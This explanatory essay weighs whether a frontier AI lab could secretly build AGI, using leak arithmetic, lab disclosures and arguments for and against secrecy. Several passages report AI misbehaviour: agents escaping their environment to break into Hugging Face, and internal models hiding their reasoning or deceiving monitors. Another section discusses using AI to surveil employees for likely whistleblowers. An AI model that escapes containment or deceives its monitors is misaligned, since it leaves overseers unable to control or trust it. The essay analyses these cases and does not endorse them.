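# Could a frontier AI lab keep an AGI project secret?

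## What a lab would have to hide, and from whom

Frontier AI labs are the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They routinely hold unreleased models, which the public cannot use. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system at least as good as the best human experts at all cognitive work, though the labs and their critics also use looser and stricter definitions. Could one of these companies build AGI and keep it secret, and if so, for how long?

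*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), a November Axios article based on leaks from more than two dozen sources, reported that both companies hold models far more powerful than any they have released. It also reported that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and whether to train new ones at all. According to the article, the internal models do not yet far surpass human intellect in virtually every field. That is a higher bar than AGI, so although Mills did not report a hidden AGI, the article leaves open how close the models are to matching experts.

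### Four secrets

To keep an AGI project secret, a lab would have to hide that the project exists, how capable its system is, how the system works, and the weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model.

One spoken sentence can reveal that the project exists. Knowing that it exists is commercially valuable to a competitor, even without further details. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists early knowledge of a new training run among the things a competitor would want.

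Outsiders can know that a model exists without knowing how good it is. In 2024 Anthropic promised to release a large model, Claude 3.5 Opus, by the end of the year, then quietly removed the date from its website. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* describes the conflicting reports that followed. Bloomberg and The Information wrote that the big labs' latest large training runs had disappointed them. SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, wrote that Opus had performed well and that Anthropic was using it internally to produce training data and reward signals for a smaller model. Nobody doubted that Opus existed, but outsiders could not tell whether it was a failure or an asset.

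Outsiders usually learn what a model can do when someone shows a result. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had produced a proof for one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*). The announcement also revealed that OpenAI had a stronger model than GPT-6 Astra, the flagship it had released days before. A result like this shows the minimum a model can do but gives little idea of how much more it can do.

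A published score can reveal as much about a lab's progress as a proof can. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's internal scores for perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next fragment of text. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* said labs normally guard such figures as trade secrets, and Pachocki conceded that they show competitors where OpenAI stands. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi pointed out that the graph showed a further gap between GPT-6.2 and the next internal model. Readers could therefore tell that a stronger model existed and roughly how much better it predicted text, but not how OpenAI had built it.

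A lab may not know how capable its own model is. Pachocki writes that nobody could tell in advance which abilities would appear at which score. GPT-4 stood at about 0.91 on the company's scale (lower is better), and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, which staff watched arrive in a single Slack thread. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, likewise expect developers to discover much of what a system can do by using it. The people who use the model to find out what it can do also learn the secret, which makes it harder to confine to a small group.

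Knowing how a system works means knowing its architecture (its internal design) and how it was trained. A researcher can remember much of this and describe it in words. The weights are far too long for anyone to memorize, so they would have to be copied out as a file. Stix and colleagues warn that a foreign state or a competitor could break into a lab's systems and take the architecture details, training methods and weights together. A thief who gets only the weights can still run the model and find out what it can do, but does not thereby learn how to build its successor.

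Companies already treat research methods separately from models and code. Under the new terms OpenAI (2025) announced with Microsoft, its largest partner, Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods would expire in 2030, or sooner if an expert panel verified AGI. That deadline did not apply to Microsoft's rights to model architecture, weights and several kinds of code.

### Five audiences

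The people who might find out are the public, rival labs, the lab's own government, foreign intelligence services and the lab's other employees. They want different things and have different ways of getting them.

The public sees what a lab releases and what reporters print. Rivals can also hire a lab's staff, and they have reason to act on small hints. Charnock and colleagues warn that competitors could speed up their own work if they learned that a lab had shifted a large amount of computing power to internal use. Foreign intelligence services can break in or recruit an insider, and they have no reason to publish what they find.

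The Manhattan Project is the standard example of a secret kept from one of these audiences but discovered by another. *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, an essay by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, notes that the project stayed hidden from Congress, which its leaders feared would cut its funding, while the Soviet Union found out. The essay predicts that the Chinese government will likewise learn of an American AGI project, whether or not the American public does.

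A lab could hide a project from some parts of its own government and not others. AI Futures Project predicts that lab leaders would tell the White House. A president who first learned of the project from a whistleblower might shut it down, whereas one who already knew would be inclined to see the whistleblower as a traitor. Congress and regulators could still know very little. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, observe that a product on the market generates user reports, outside research and press coverage, while a system used only inside a company generates none of these. Regulators cannot independently determine which internal systems exist. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, requires quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use, but these are confidential and no independent party verifies them.

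A lab would also have to hide the project from employees who don't work on it. It can limit what they know by siloing, which means giving each employee only the information their own work requires. Employees might pass the secret on, either by leaking or by whistleblowing. A leak is an unauthorised release of inside information, whatever the motive. Whistleblowing is reporting danger or wrongdoing to a regulator, a board, a journalist or the public. The two overlap, but a report made to a regulator through a lawful channel need not be a leak.

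The table gives five hypothetical events and the audiences each would reach.

| Event | What escapes | Who learns it | Who may still not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| An engineer mentions a new training run to a friend on another team | That the project exists | Other employees | The public, rivals, governments |
| The lab publishes a proof that an internal model found | Part of what the system can do | Everyone | Nobody, though the methods and weights stay inside |
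| A researcher joins a competitor and remembers what worked | How the system works | One rival | The public, governments |
| A foreign service copies the model file unnoticed | The weights, and with them the system's abilities | That service | The public, the lab's own government, the lab itself |
| The lab sends a regulator a confidential summary | That internal use carries certain risks | Part of its own government | The public, rivals |

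Some outsiders, such as business partners, fit none of the five groups. Under the 2025 terms, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research covered models intended only for internal deployment or research, so OpenAI could owe Microsoft access to a model it hid from the market.

### From training to release

In Pachocki's simplified account, a lab builds a very large computer and uses it for pretraining, in which the model learns to predict a huge amount of data. Researchers then draw out particular abilities by finetuning, which is further training on chosen examples, and by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and is rewarded for success.

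A lab can't hide pretraining from the researchers who designed the run, the engineers who keep the machines going, or the executives who gave them the computing power. These people know that a large model is coming but can't yet know how good it will be. Finetuning and reinforcement learning bring in more researchers and the people who write the tasks. Testing adds evaluators, security staff, and sometimes the first outsiders. Charnock and colleagues note, for example, that Anthropic and OpenAI have let British and American government testers examine non-public versions of their safety filters.

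The next stage, which often begins before testing ends, is internal deployment, in which the lab uses the model in its own work, whether or not it ever releases it. Stix and colleagues apply the term only to systems that nobody outside the developer can use. Charnock and colleagues also include models that are on sale, provided the lab uses them for sensitive tasks such as AI research. This wider definition is more useful for studying secrecy, because a lab can sell a model and still hide how it uses that model internally.

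The number of people who know about a model can grow quickly once a lab deploys it internally. Anthropic described its Mythos model as "widely used internally during the later stages of its development", and reported that staff who used a preview version were on average four times as productive. A lab that limited such a model to a handful of people would give up much of that gain, at least while it depended on human researchers. Charnock and colleagues would like labs to disclose, among other things, how many employees have access to their best internal models.

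When a lab releases a model, sales staff, lawyers, press officers and business partners have to know about it, and soon afterwards everyone else does. Release reveals that the model exists and much of what it can do, but the lab can still keep its methods and weights secret. Some of the capability may also stay hidden because, as Kwon and Casper explain, labs often use "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request, and can give them permissions that no customer gets, such as launching training runs.

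The disclosure lag is the time between a lab gaining a capability and the public learning of it. Stix and colleagues found that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its release, and that OpenAI completed Voice Engine, a speech system, in late 2022 but didn't make it public until early 2024. AI Futures Project puts the typical lag for a frontier capability at three to nine months, but calls this a guess. The start of the lag can be hard to date. According to Kwon and Casper, internal systems tend to change continuously and without numbered versions, so there may be no particular day when a lab acquires AGI and begins to conceal it.

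### The dispute over the label

A lab could also hide AGI in plain view, by admitting to a powerful system and denying that it deserves the name.

The definition at the head of this section is close to AI Futures Project's, which requires a system to be as good as the best humans at every cognitive task, skill or job. OpenAI's 2018 charter sets a lower bar: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), a Chinese analysis, lists other yardsticks in use. François Chollet, who devised the ARC-AGI tests, looks at how efficiently a system learns, Google DeepMind looks at its profile across many mental abilities, and Anthropic looks at how much it speeds up research. Whether a model qualifies as AGI can therefore depend on which yardstick is used.

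In September 2026, people disagreed about whether OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was AGI, even though the model's existence was public. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to the AGI era, but when one of them asked whether this was a formal declaration, he replied, in Huxiu's account, that the term had become more of a mission-level concept. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said AGI had arrived but offered no definition, as Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026) noted. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disagreed. He thought Astra might meet one or two of ten criteria he had drawn up with the policy researcher Miles Brundage, according to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada*. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported that the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI tests, said even a near-perfect score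 on its latest test was no proof of AGI. It would be harder still to argue about a model that only its makers could test.

For some years the AGI label had contractual force. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) describes a provision under which Microsoft would lose commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI reached AGI. According to one report, the two companies privately defined AGI as the ability to generate about $100 billion in profits. The 2025 terms added the expert panel to check any declaration OpenAI made. This was a limited safeguard because, under the terms OpenAI published, the panel came in only after OpenAI had chosen to declare AGI. In April, OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would no longer depend on its technological progress, which Willison interprets as the end of the clause. Exame's *OpenAI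 e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) concluded that there is now no panel and that OpenAI has no formal duty to announce AGI.

To find out whether a lab is hiding something, it is therefore better to ask about particular abilities, such as whether its internal system can do its researchers' work, than to ask whether the lab has AGI.

### Could it be hidden, and should it be?

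AI Futures Project argues that a lab could keep AGI secret for some months, and would do so by default. Only a few siloed teams, the leadership and the security staff would need to know about the latest systems, and AGI would take over research that now requires people. Those months could matter a great deal if they coincided with an intelligence explosion, when AI systems do AI research and each generation speeds up the next. AI Futures Project acknowledges that it could be wrong because the training might be inherently hard to conceal, for example if the system had to learn from millions of conversations with customers.

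The opposing view is that the project would leak, because training, testing and using a frontier model involves many people, any of whom can talk. Mills's two dozen sources support this view. They disclosed that stronger models exist and, broadly, what those models can do, but a lab might fail to hide that much and still keep its methods and weights secret.

Whether hiding AGI would be wise is a separate question from whether it is possible. AI Futures Project thinks secrecy is feasible but dangerous, because a tiny group would decide whether the system was trustworthy and would hold whatever power it conferred. Someone could just as coherently believe that a hidden project would be safer but doubt that anyone could keep it hidden.

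## The case that a lab could hide AGI for months

Most of the case that a lab could hide AGI comes from two essays published in 2025. The first is an AI Futures Project essay that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published in April after leaving it in draft for a year. The second, *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, is an Effective Altruism Forum post whose author warns that it may not meet readers' standards of rigour.

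Kokotajlo expects secrecy by default, whereas the forum post calls a secret intelligence explosion "somewhat unlikely, but plausible and concerning". They also differ slightly on what would be kept secret. Kokotajlo has a system in mind, while the forum post is about the intelligence explosion itself, a process its author expects to end with systems that surpass people in every interesting domain.

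### Why leaders would want to hide it

Labs already wait before announcing what they have, by Kokotajlo's guess for three to nine months. He predicts that lab leaders would try to extend this delay for AGI while using the system to automate their research and build stronger ones. They would fear that publicity would cause chaos and a public backlash, make rivals race harder, or lead opponents at home and abroad to get the project shut down or slowed.

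The forum post adds that a company whose best model mainly does AI research gains less from offering it to millions of customers, and can go on selling weaker models. Theft also becomes more damaging, because a foreign state that stole a model able to speed up research could soon catch up, if it had enough computing power to run it. A lab would probably tighten its security in response, and its staff would then say less about what the models can do.

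Officials who saw a military advantage in an AGI system would probably want it kept secret, as they do with other large military projects. But a company that feared nationalisation might hide the project from the government too.

Kokotajlo predicts that leaders would tell the White House, partly because of how a president would react to a whistleblower. In a footnote he adds that the White House could help the lab prevent whistleblowing and discredit anyone who spoke out anyway, and that probably no other part of the government could close the project without the president's approval. The president couldn't judge the technical safety arguments himself, and would hesitate to consult many outside experts because each one might leak. Telling the White House would therefore make it easier to keep the secret from most other audiences.

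American officials have said things that fit this prediction. In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States couldn't pause AI development because China wouldn't, according to Axios. A president who agreed with him might well listen to a lab that asked for help keeping its system from China. But Bessent was talking about an open race, so his remark is weak evidence of how a White House would treat a whistleblower from a hidden project.

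When the forum post appeared, labs rarely had internal models much better than their public ones, so its author had to explain why they would start holding back their best models. By November 2026, that gap had opened. Mills's sources attributed it to safety problems and did not mention a wish for secrecy, but the argument depends on the gap, whatever its cause.

Labs also have reasons to show off what they have, and in 2026 they often did. Mills notes that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased "research" version of Claude, the company's model, to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproved for more than 150 years. Anthropic was also open with investors about its direction. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), summarises the prospectus the company filed before selling shares to the public. By his account, the core of the business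 plan is "closing the loop", which means having AI improve itself, and Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. After that filing, Anthropic can hardly hide that it is trying to do this, though it could still hide that it had succeeded.

### AI workers as keepers of secrets

Under the heading "Three can keep a secret if two are AIs", the forum post's author expects AI systems to do most of the work in an intelligence explosion, so the number of people who know about the project could fall just as it became most important. This is a reply to the obvious objection that hundreds of people would have to know, and that a group that large can't keep a secret.

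The lab would first have AI do much of the work of improving its models, starting with the tasks of junior staff. It would move those employees to other teams, because a sudden wave of departures would look suspicious. The author thinks the lab could explain even layoffs as an effort to keep only the most talented people. A very small team of research scientists would then direct thousands of AI workers, organised in hierarchies and supplied with enormous computing power. Kokotajlo likewise expects AGI research to need fewer people than earlier secret technology projects such as Dragonfly, Google's censored search engine for China, and Maven, its image-analysis work for the Pentagon.

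AI workers would also be easier to keep quiet than the people they replaced. The forum post describes an imagined researcher on a secret military project in North Korea who can't leave the site for years, takes frequent lie-detector tests, and has to assume that someone is reading every note and listening to every conversation. Even the news the researcher hears about other parts of the project may be fake. The author suspects that many autocracies would run all their secret projects this way if it cost less and didn't slow the work down.

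Most measures for stopping workers from leaking are easy to apply to AI workers. An AI system doesn't go home in the evening, and the lab can store all its inputs, outputs and internal states. The lab can also question the system far more invasively than it could a person, and then erase its memory. No employment law or system of rights prevents this.

The lab would then use its AI to monitor the remaining people. AI systems could watch all computer use inside the company for signs that someone was preparing to blow the whistle, and build profiles of employees so that managers could keep likely whistleblowers away from sensitive work. Kokotajlo expects that the lab's security teams would want AGI to monitor the network and work out who might be leaking.

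Siloing would also slow research less. Normally, siloed employees can't see results that would help them and don't know whom to ask. In the forum post's scenario, each employee has an AI assistant that can raise their access when a task requires it. Employees see only the results they need, and still have little idea how capable the lab's best system has become.

One of the post's reviewers doubted that labs would do this, because they respect their employees' wishes and because large organisations are slow to reorganise. The author thought these objections were reasonable but minor, provided senior leaders were determined. Another difficulty is that someone has to decide which projects are sensitive and which employees look like whistleblowers, and whoever runs the surveillance would learn a good deal about what the lab was hiding.

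### A secret of months

A lab wouldn't have to keep these arrangements going for long. The forum post raises the question of whether society would notice and change course in time if the intelligence explosion took only a few months. Most of the data-centre construction would be over before the explosion began, and a lab could decline to run the tests that would show how capable its systems had become.

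Keeping a secret for less time and among fewer people both reduce the risk of a leak, and the two effects multiply. As an illustration, if every insider had the same small chance of talking in any given month, the risk would depend on the number of insiders multiplied by the number of months. Fifty people keeping a secret for half a year add up to 300 person-months, while a thousand people over three years add up to 36,000, or 120 times as many chances for someone to talk. Real insiders don't all have the same chance of talking, and the forum post concedes that the risk of a leak grows with the importance of the secret. A small team that had just built AGI would have a stronger reason to speak than a large team working on an ordinary product.

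A short delay also hides more when progress is fast. When a commenter on the post doubted that AI would improve in a sudden jump, the author replied that progress might be smooth inside a company and still look like a series of jumps from outside. If a lab's research speeds up but it keeps releasing models at the same intervals, each release will be a bigger improvement than the last.

In November 2026, METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models, reported its findings from eleven weeks of examining Anthropic's internal data. It found that scores for Anthropic's models on a combined benchmark index had grown about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. At that speed, a delay of three to nine months would hide about as much progress as the company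 used to make in six to eighteen months.

METR also listed three recent models that Anthropic had not released. The oldest, code-named Model 2, finished training in July and was still unreleased when METR published its findings in early November. That delay of three to four months is already within Kokotajlo's range. But the example is weak evidence about whether a lab could keep a model secret, because the public learned of these models from an evaluator Anthropic had invited in.

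Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 is a better test. The company gave METR a private version as well as the published one, and METR said the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, and finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. The public heard this nearly four months later, and might have waited longer if Anthropic had not given METR access.

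Outsiders who relied on released models could easily have missed the acceleration. Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could be read as showing one jump, at the model called Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. That reading fails once the internal models are included. He was surprised that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

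Mowshowitz also gives reasons to doubt that Anthropic had hidden much. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic's documentation for another model, Opus 5.5, had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, and people inside the labs had been saying publicly and loudly that progress was accelerating. Many outsiders seem to have discounted what they heard, so a lab in that position may not need perfect secrecy, although how readily people believe insiders is a separate problem from secrecy.

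Even after METR's visit, Anthropic kept secret how it was achieving the speed-up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, but let it publish its broad conclusions about risk. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this made the work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports his argument that revealing exactly what was driving the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap. The public therefore learned roughly how fast Anthropic was moving, but little that would help rivals copy it.

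### How much of the research AI was doing in 2026

The mechanism depends on AI replacing most of a lab's researchers, and by late 2026 that hadn't happened at Anthropic, the lab with the most detailed published figures. Anthropic said in September that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The figure is for August, comes from Anthropic's own ratings and refers to work under human supervision. Anthropic rated none of the work as fully autonomous (EconoTimes, 2026, *Claude Rated "Lead" for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous*).

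METR also found that human researchers remained in control and that most of the acceleration came from their using AI as an assistant, though The Indian Express quotes it as seeing "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon". McCandlish summarizes METR as concluding that AI couldn't yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own. OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", Axios reported, and it aims to have an AI researcher by March 2028. An AI intern still needs a human supervisor, who would know what it was working on.

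Staffing at Anthropic has started to change in the way the forum post described. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), which draws on company records, found that by August 2026 employees' AI agents (systems that carry out tasks over many steps) were working six hours for every hour a person worked. In the company's research organisations the ratio was 19 to one, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*. Juniors, whose jobs the forum post had expected AI to take over first, fell from 27% of technical hires to 9%, and about a third of the managers in machine learning said they were hiring less because of AI.

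But Anthropic tripled in size within a year, and it hired more technical staff in absolute terms even as the share of juniors fell, according to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*. Competition probably explains this growth. Employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model told METR that they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. These are informal answers from interviews and Slack polls, and people are poor judges of their own productivity. Taken at face value, they mean that Anthropic could have done the same research with a twelfth of the people, but it chose to do much more research with more people.

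If METR could poll users of Anthropic's best internal model on the company's chat system, then Anthropic had not confined that model to a handful of people.

Human attention has become the scarce resource. Claude wrote 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. Earlier in the year, people's capacity to review that code had already become the constraint, as The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported. The company called this an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about speeding up only part of a process. If people still do a share h of the work, and AI does the rest s times as fast as before, the whole process speeds up by

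1 / (h + (1 − h) / s).

If people still do a tenth of the work and AI does the rest a hundred times as fast, the whole project goes only about nine times as fast, and no improvement in the AI could make it more than ten times as fast. To go faster, the lab would have to cut the human share or add reviewers, and each reviewer sees some of what the AI is doing.

Employees who review agents' work may see a great deal of it. Wilmers and colleagues calculate that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Staff have responded by building monitoring tools that show what the agents are doing. These tools help the lab run its agents, but they could make siloing harder, since an employee who can see the agents' work clearly can learn a good deal about what the lab is doing.

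### When AI workers give the project away

In the summer of 2026, some of OpenAI's agents got out of their intended environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. This contradicts the forum post's assumption that AI systems can't leave their workplace. Mills reported that unreleased models were responsible for the break-in. OpenAI then paused parts of its frontier development, according to Axios.

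An intrusion of this kind can expose a project even if no employee talks. The victim has its own records and no duty of confidentiality to the lab. It will usually want to know who was responsible, and it may tell the police, its customers or the press before the lab has decided what to say. According to the forum post, the public would take news of real-world harm more seriously than an insider's claim that a model was very capable.

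The incident also has limits as evidence. It showed outsiders that OpenAI had agents able to do such a thing, but not how OpenAI had built them. OpenAI also wasn't trying to hide that it had powerful internal models, and a lab set on secrecy could isolate its AI workers more strictly. However, Mills's sources said the newest models had proved difficult or even impossible to contain in internal tests, so a lab couldn't be sure this would work.

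Constant monitoring may also give a lab less assurance than it seems to. The forum post's author acknowledges in a footnote that storing everything an AI system does is different from understanding its thinking. According to Mills's sources, the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning entirely or gave a deceptive account of it to satisfy the people watching. A lab would then have a complete record of its AI workers' activity and still not know what they were about to do. Erasing an AI system's memory also wouldn't help once a message had left the lab.

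AI workers might also reveal a project deliberately. Kokotajlo says a small group of leaders would have to decide, among other things, whether their AI systems should blow the whistle to the public or the government if the leaders appeared to have become corrupt. A lab that wanted secrecy would presumably train its systems to stay silent. With a hundred employees, a lab can try to identify the two or three most likely to talk, but thousands of AI workers may be copies of a single model. If training failed to remove a tendency to disclose, every copy would have it, and any copy in a situation that triggered it could reveal the project.

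### How few people does a lab need?

Knowing how few people a lab needs to run frontier research and keep up with its rivals would settle the disagreement. Kokotajlo imagines that a few dozen people would be responsible for checking whether the latest systems were trustworthy. The leadership and the security staff would also know about the systems. In one of Anthropic's scenarios, companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*.

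The number of researchers needed is roughly the lab's original research staff (say 1,000 at a hypothetical lab), multiplied by the share of the work that still needs a person and by how many times faster the lab wants to go.

| Share of the work that people still do | People needed at the old pace | People needed at ten times the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 1,000 |
| 1% | 10 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 10 |

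This calculation leaves out executives, security staff and the engineers who keep the computers running, and it assumes that research can be divided into equal pieces. But it shows why automation alone hasn't made secrecy easier. A lab that uses all its gains from automation to work faster can automate nine-tenths of its research and still need everyone it started with. Anthropic was moving in this direction in 2026, when each person was getting far more work done than before and the company had three times as many people.

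The human share of the work could fall quickly. The Indian Express reports that METR found no sign of significant bottlenecks that would stop further progress. Kokotajlo's prediction would look much stronger if a lab designed, trained and tested a frontier model with fewer than a hundred people aware of what it could do, and didn't fall behind its competitors. It would look weaker if labs kept adding researchers while AI did more of the work. Outsiders could track this if labs published how many employees have access to their best internal models, as Charnock and colleagues propose. That figure would probably overstate how many people a secret project needs, since many people can use a model that only a few would need to build.

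## The case that it would come out: many insiders, each able to talk

People who doubt that a lab could hide AGI usually start with the number of employees who would know about it. Any of these insiders can talk, whether out of conscience, vanity, a quarrel with a manager or carelessness. The lab has to keep all of them quiet every day, because a single leak could expose the project and can't be undone.

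In 1999 the philosopher Brian Keeley used this argument against the theory that a federal agency had a part in the Oklahoma City bombing. He found it impossible to believe that no agent would have confessed, "if not to the press, then to a lover or a family member". Hagen (2022) replies in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* that Keeley presents incredulity as fact, since nobody can count the secrets that people tell their families and that go no further. Both positions depend on how often insiders talk.

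### The arithmetic

Suppose that each of N insiders has the same chance p of leaking in any year, and that no insider's decision affects another's. One insider stays quiet for a year with probability 1 − p. All of them stay quiet for t years with probability (1 − p)^(N·t), so the chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − p)^(N·t).

Over half a year, which is within Kokotajlo's range of three to nine months, a thousand insiders add up to 500 person-years. If three insiders in a thousand leak each year (p = 0.003, a figure chosen only for illustration), the chance of at least one leak is about 78%. With 50 insiders, it falls to about 7%. But if p is 0.000004, the chance is only about 0.2% even with a thousand insiders.

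So a leak from a large project is likely at the higher rate and very unlikely at the lower one.

### Where the low estimate comes from

The lower figure comes from David Robert Grimes's *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016). Grimes wanted to show that hoaxes such as a faked moon landing would have been exposed long ago. He took three real scandals that an insider had revealed, assumed that each had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did, and calculated p from that.

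Grimes estimated how often insiders leak from three secrets that were exposed. One was PRISM, the US National Security Agency (NSA) surveillance programme that the contractor Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. Assuming 30,000 people and six years, Grimes calculated 4.09 leaks per million people per year. The Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service left Black men with syphilis untreated, gave almost the same rate, based on 6,700 people and 25 years. The third case, bad forensic science at the FBI's laboratory, involved 500 people over six years and gave a rate of 245 per million, about 60 times the PRISM figure. Grimes used the lowest of the three rates so that his assumptions would favour the conspirators.

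His formula differs a little from the one above. He calculates the chance that somebody leaks within a year, then treats that as the average number of leaks per year. This average can never exceed one, so his formula gives at most a 39% chance of a leak within six months, even with a million insiders. At low leak rates this makes no difference, and the chance with a thousand insiders is still 0.2%. At p = 0.003, his formula gives 38% and the simpler one gives 78%. The simpler formula fits a lab better, because a thousand people with strong reasons to talk can easily produce more than one leak a year.

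Readers soon found a different mistake in the original paper, which was that the chance that a secret had already come out could fall as the people who knew it died. nmrqip (2016), in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, a comment on the journal's website, compared this to dead patients coming back to life. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) fixed the equations for groups that change in size. His main conclusions didn't change, because they assumed a constant number of conspirators. He used the corrected form again in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*. The error hardly matters for a secret that a lab keeps for a few months.

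Grimes's choice of data matters much more. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, points out that 30,000 was the NSA's entire workforce, and that only hundreds of people, or even tens, may have known about PRISM. If 300 knew, p is a hundred times higher. Grimes also counted the FBI's whole forensic staff of 500, although by his own account 28 examiners were involved in the misleading hair analysis. With 28 people, p is about 0.004, slightly above the illustrative figure.

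| How p is estimated | p per year | Chance of a leak in half a year, 50 insiders | Chance of a leak in half a year, 1,000 insiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, counting all 30,000 NSA staff | 0.000004 | 0.01% | 0.2% |
| PRISM, if only 300 people knew | 0.0004 | 1% | 18% |
| FBI laboratory, counting all 500 staff | 0.000245 | 0.6% | 12% |
| FBI laboratory, counting 28 hair examiners | 0.004 | 10% | 87% |

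Counting too many insiders lowers Grimes's estimate of p, but another flaw raises it. Robbins and Hagen both object that he looked only at secrets that came out. Secrets that held would lower the average, but by their nature they are missing from any list. Grimes acknowledges both problems and thinks the true p is probably higher than his estimate. The journal's editor, Chris Bauch, defended the paper by saying that three estimates were better than none. That is fair, but the three scandals yield values a thousandfold apart, depending on whom one counts, so they can't settle what would happen at an AI lab.

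### Who counts as an insider

No lab publishes N, the number of people who know the secret. Kokotajlo's scenario would put it somewhere near 50 or 100, while Anthropic's practice in 2026 suggests a much larger figure. Grimes himself thought that secrets probably last more because few people know them than because those people are unusually discreet. That would make secrecy easier for a lab that could replace most of its staff with AI workers.

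However, people who had no part in keeping a secret often expose it. Hagen cites the philosopher M Dentith, who noticed that none of Grimes's three whistleblowers was a conspirator. Frederic Whitehurst took no part in the fraud he reported at the FBI laboratory, and Peter Buxtun heard about the Tuskegee study through his job at the Public Health Service. N should therefore include everyone well placed to discover the secret. At a lab, that might include an engineer who notices that computing power is unaccounted for, or an evaluator who sees a score that no known model could have reached.

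### One leak may not be enough

Grimes assumes that a single leak ends a secret. Hagen replies that several people had disclosed parts of the NSA's surveillance before Snowden leaked documents about it. In 2006 Mark Klein, a technician at AT&T, alleged that the company was giving the agency access to vast amounts of data. Reporters covered his claim and Congress got involved, but little came of it. Two NSA employees, Thomas Drake and Bill Binney, also came forward, but most of the press ignored them.

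The Tuskegee researchers published their work in medical journals throughout the study. A group of Black professionals, including a Public Health Service employee, sent an editorial denouncing the study to the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*, but nothing happened.

The formula can allow for this if p counts only the leaks that people believe. If one leak in five convinces anyone, the 78% chance for a thousand insiders drops to about 26%. An employee who says the lab has AGI, without a document or a demonstration, could easily be in Klein's position, particularly as outsiders have heard large claims from AI companies for years. A rival or a foreign intelligence service needs less convincing than the public.

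Hagen, following the philosopher David Coady, adds that a plan can succeed even if the secret eventually comes out, as long as it is kept long enough. For example, a lab that wanted six months to automate its research in secret would have that time if no convincing leak came until the seventh month.

### When insiders move together

The formula also assumes that insiders decide independently, but colleagues rarely do. A broken promise, a frightening test result or a sacked manager can change many minds in the same week, as Google found with Dragonfly and Maven.

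Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that, during the six months, the leaders of a lab with a thousand insiders do something the staff find intolerable. If they do, p rises to 0.01, and if they don't, it stays at 0.0001. The chance of a leak is then about 24%, because a leak is almost certain in the first case and unlikely in the second. Someone who had measured p in quiet times would put the chance at 5%, and someone who averaged p across the two cases but still treated each insider as independent would put it at 65%.

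A shared grievance can therefore cause several leaks at once after months with none, so a record without leaks is weak evidence of how staff will behave in a crisis. Several leakers can also confirm one another's accounts, which avoids the problem Klein had. Mills's article drew on more than two dozen people, and a lab would find them much harder to dismiss than a single disgruntled engineer.

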